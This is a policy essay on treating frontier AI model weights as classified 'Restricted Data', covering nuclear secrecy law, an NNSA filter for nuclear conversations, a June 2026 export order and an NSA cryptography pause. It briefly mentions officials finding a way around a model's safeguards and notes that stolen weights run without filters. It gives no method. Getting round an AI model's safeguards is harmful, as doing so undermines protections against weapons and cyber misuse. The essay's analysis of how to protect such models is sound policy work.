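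The criminal provisions also cover any document, plan, model or instrument "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data. Congress meant physical models in 1954, but the phrase could plausibly include a file of weights. If an AI model memorized a secret design during training and repeats it when asked the right question, its weights contain the design roughly as an encrypted book contains its text, even though nobody can read the design directly from the numbers.

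It is harder to say how the law should treat a model that has memorized nothing secret but could work out a weapon design from general physics. Such a model is more like a physicist. The law doesn't classify physicists themselves, although it would cover what they wrote down. If the law treated every file that could produce Restricted Data as Restricted Data, the category might eventually include any sufficiently capable scientific model.

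Zhang and Henderson suggest looking at what the public can retrieve. An open-weight model might be born secret if anyone can get nuclear secrets out of it. If a developer's filters can prevent its model from revealing them, perhaps only the outputs are secret. This reading would let companies keep selling access to their models, but it would create no duty to protect the weights. A thief would take the weights without the filters, so the same file would be ordinary property before the theft and Restricted Data afterward. Lawmakers who want to prevent theft have to consider what the model could reveal without its filters.

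The developer's state of mind matters too. Zhang and Henderson point out that once the government had shown the information was dangerous, Warren more or less assumed the magazine had reason to believe its article could injure the country. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer that has publicly warned of weapons risks. A company that tests its models carefully and publishes the results might therefore be in more legal danger than one that doesn't test. Any secrecy law should protect companies that test in good faith and report what they find.

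### What secrecy would change for a company

If weights were Restricted Data, a developer would have to reorganize much of its work.

| | At AI companies now | If the weights were Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with access | People the company has vetted and approved | People with a government clearance, usually the Energy Department's Q clearance, who need the weights for their work |
| Storage | The company's own or rented data centers | Buildings, computers and networks that the government has approved |
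| Foreign employees | Many, including senior researchers | Almost none, apart from exchanges under agreements between governments |
| Customers | Anyone who passes the account checks | Cleared users, unless the government approved a way to release filtered answers |
| Publication | The company decides | A crime for the weights, and government review for related research |

A commercial model can run under classification rules. In 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory made OpenAI's reasoning models available to weapons scientists on Venado, a supercomputer connected to a classified network. But those scientists already had clearances and worked at secure sites. A company could not require the same of millions of customers, so classifying a model would probably limit its use to the government and its contractors.

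### Testing models with classified nuclear knowledge

A company without access to nuclear secrets can't tell whether a bomb design from its model would work. So since April 2024, Anthropic has let the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the American nuclear arsenal, test Claude models in a Top Secret environment. The testers know the right answers but give Anthropic only more general findings, because confirming that an answer is correct would reveal Restricted Data.

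In August 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced a filter that separates dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones, such as questions about power plants or medical isotopes. NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that people without security clearances could see, and Anthropic used it to write hundreds of artificial conversations. In preliminary tests, the filter caught about 95 percent of the dangerous conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones.

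The government can thus apply its secret knowledge to a commercial model without making the model secret. But outsiders cannot check the findings, and a filter offers no protection once the weights are stolen. Zhang and Henderson add that private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies, but smaller developers will need a clear public process as their models improve. They also want tests of AI agents that do research with outside tools, because an agent might reconstruct a secret that its underlying model does not contain.

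### Why biology and chemistry have no equivalent

According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information* (2002), the Atomic Energy Acts are the only US statutes that have set up a program to restrict the spread of information. The president can classify scientific information that bears on national security, but only if the government owns it, produced it or controls it. The president normally can't classify a discovery that a company or university makes with its own money.

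Much of the difference comes from history. Knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons began in a secret government project and had few civilian uses. Biologists use the same techniques to study a disease, make a vaccine or build a weapon, and thousands of laboratories had published their methods before anyone proposed to restrict them. Lawmakers therefore mostly regulated materials and intentions. Laboratories must register to hold certain pathogens and toxins, and an international treaty restricts chemicals and provides for factory inspections. A federal law from 1999 makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends or knows that the student will use the lesson for a violent crime.

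This approach was tested in 2011, when a government advisory board asked journals to leave key details out of two papers on H5N1 bird flu that had been altered to spread through the air between ferrets. The board had no power to require the cuts. It changed its mind the following March after seeing revised versions, and both papers were published in full.

Existing law is thus strongest for nuclear weapons, where a model adds least because a state still needs fissile material. It is weakest for new pathogens, where a stolen model may matter most and where Anthropic's current thresholds apply. Congress could not just copy the nuclear definition, because "all data" on biological weapons would include much of ordinary microbiology. A better law might cover only the weights of models found dangerous in a specified test. Computing power used in training would be a simpler trigger, since regulators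 can measure it in advance, but Tech Policy Press warns that later fine-tuning can change what a model can do without crossing a computing threshold.

### The export-control order of June 2026

The US government has already restricted two AI models without classifying them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an export-control order it received on June 12, 2026 barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The order led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone.

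The government was concerned about cyberattacks, not weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the method had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

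The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs an export license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales that might help Chinese weapons programs, but never so broadly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that power in June. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other agency formally reviewed the order, and that the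 official in charge of export controls said no review was required.

On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the license requirement for Mythos 5. It withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to the models the next day. The episode shows how quickly the government can stop a company from offering a model. But the order set no rules for storing the weights, so it did little to prevent a foreign intelligence service from stealing them. It also depended on Anthropic being able to switch the models off. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that action after a release may fail if a model is open or its weights have otherwise become known.

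### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

The government came closer to secrecy later that year, when AI models began to find weaknesses in encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. One would expect this concern from the argument for state-proof security, although here it was about research findings as well as weights.

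Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the matter who say all three companies paused such research at the NSA's request. VandeHei found it unclear whether all three did. The NSA was also considering whether people in the AI industry should need government clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and whether the agency should get a first look at important findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

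In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had promptly told the government, and saw no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They did not mention a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

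The NSA has wanted such powers before. In the late 1970s its director, Bobby Inman, suggested giving the agency authority over cryptography research like the Energy Department's over nuclear research. Congress did not grant it, though for a time many researchers agreed to submit their papers voluntarily. Cryptographers now face a problem much like the one the *Progressive* editors faced. One of the Reuters sources said that some non-American researchers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

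| | Restricted Data | June export controls | NSA request and proposed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Nuclear weapons and materials information, whoever produces it | Two Anthropic models | Research on breaking encryption with AI |
| Who loses access | Everyone without a clearance and a need for it | Foreigners by law, everyone in practice | Researchers during a pause, and later perhaps anyone without a clearance |
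| Legal force | A statute with long prison terms | An order under export law | A request, with the status of the rules unclear |
| Duty to guard against theft | Yes, under detailed rules | No storage rules | None reported, though two companies tightened security |
| Duration | Until the government declassifies it | 18 days | Unresolved in early December |

### What a secrecy law could achieve

The best argument for classification is that it would give companies powers they lack. The SL5 Task Force could not say whether private vetting of employees would ever be good enough to stop planted agents. Under a secrecy law, the government would investigate everyone with access to the weights, and those people would know that selling a copy could mean life in prison. The law would also bind every American developer, so no company would lose ground to a domestic rival by obeying it. A government could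 provide much of this protection without running development.

Secrecy has also slowed a weapons program before. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe how physicists outside Germany began to withhold papers on nuclear fission in 1940, including one showing that graphite works well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly, turned to heavy water instead, and never obtained enough of it. Withholding the graphite result mattered even though the basic science was already public. But this success depended on a German error, and a state with a stolen model could ask it for the missing detail.

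The threat of prison may also deter less than it seems. Mark and Scher note that prosecutions over Restricted Data are very rare, partly because a trial might expose more secrets. A foreign spy working from abroad also has little to fear from an American court.

Classification does not guarantee security either. The NSA had clearances, isolated networks and legal powers that an AI company lacks, but in 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that it had obtained from the agency. North Korean hackers soon used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

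### Free speech

A law that made AI research secret would face a serious constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat it as a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They still call classifying research a sound policy for restricting dangerous AI, and see the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent.

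Mark and Scher think model weights have much weaker free-speech protection than research. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that kept him from publishing an encryption program. An appeals court sided with him because programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, but it did not extend this reasoning to the machine-readable version. Mark and Scher argue that weights resemble the machine-readable version, because they instruct a computer and nobody discusses them number by number. Training methods are more like source code. A law limited to weights would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge than one covering all dangerous AI research, but states could still learn from published methods.

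Congress would probably have to pass either law. Mark and Scher doubt that agencies could claim such broad powers under existing statutes, and worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI. Just Security similarly expects courts to block a rule requiring government approval before a model's release if the rule has no clear basis in law.

### What secrecy would cost

Classifying a model would keep it from most of the scientists who could use it for good. A model that can design a pathogen may also be the best tool for designing a vaccine, and most vaccine researchers have no security clearance. American AI companies employ many foreign experts, who would lose access to the most important work. If those experts moved to laboratories abroad, they could strengthen the weapons programs that the law was meant to hold back.

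A delay is harmful if foreign models are close behind. One Reuters source said the cryptography pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would freely do the research that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". His objection is strong against a ban on research but weaker against protecting one model's weights, because a foreign laboratory that wants the same abilities still has to train its own model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took the other side on cryptography, saying the government was right to decide who sees such work.

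Secrecy can also hide danger from the people it threatens. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He likens this to a secret regulatory regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that officials finalized their framework for reviewing frontier models in August 2026 but declined to publish it. Voters can't judge whether such a system is too strict or lenient, and a developer outside it can't tell what would bring its model under review.

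An agency that both breaks codes and protects them poses a further problem, because if it gets a first look at a new weakness, it might prefer to exploit it for a while. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Soghoian as saying that one never knows "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". In this case the NSA did warn the public, on December 2, and Anthropic and OpenAI then said they would finish moving to stronger encryption in the first half of 2027 rather than several years later. Hospitals and vaccine makers would need a similar warning about a model that could design new pathogens, and a blanket secrecy rule would make it harder to warn them.

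### Guarding the weights without hiding the model

Zhang and Henderson ask whether restricting information is the right approach, since Morland and Phillips got so far without AI. They want the government to publish clear thresholds for when a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy, and they suggest that policy may need to focus more on later steps toward a weapon. Focusing on later steps would work better for nuclear programs, which need uranium and centrifuges, than for biological ones.

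A law could also require strong security without making the model secret. American nuclear power plants work roughly this way. Private companies own them, their locations are public, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells the owners what kind of attacker they must be able to stop. The details are confidential, and the commission stages mock attacks to test the guards. An AI regulator could similarly require SL4 or SL5 for any model past a published threshold, provide background checks for the few people with access to the weights, and classify only the details of the defenses and the most dangerous test results. The company could still serve customers, employ foreign researchers on other work, and tell the public what its model can do.

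Since 1967, however, the nuclear rules have not required plant owners to defend against attacks by foreign governments, because Congress and the courts have treated that as the job of the armed forces. A law on model weights would have to cover foreign governments, since its purpose would be to stop them from stealing the weights. It would also have to specify which parts of the defense the company must pay for and which the government must provide.
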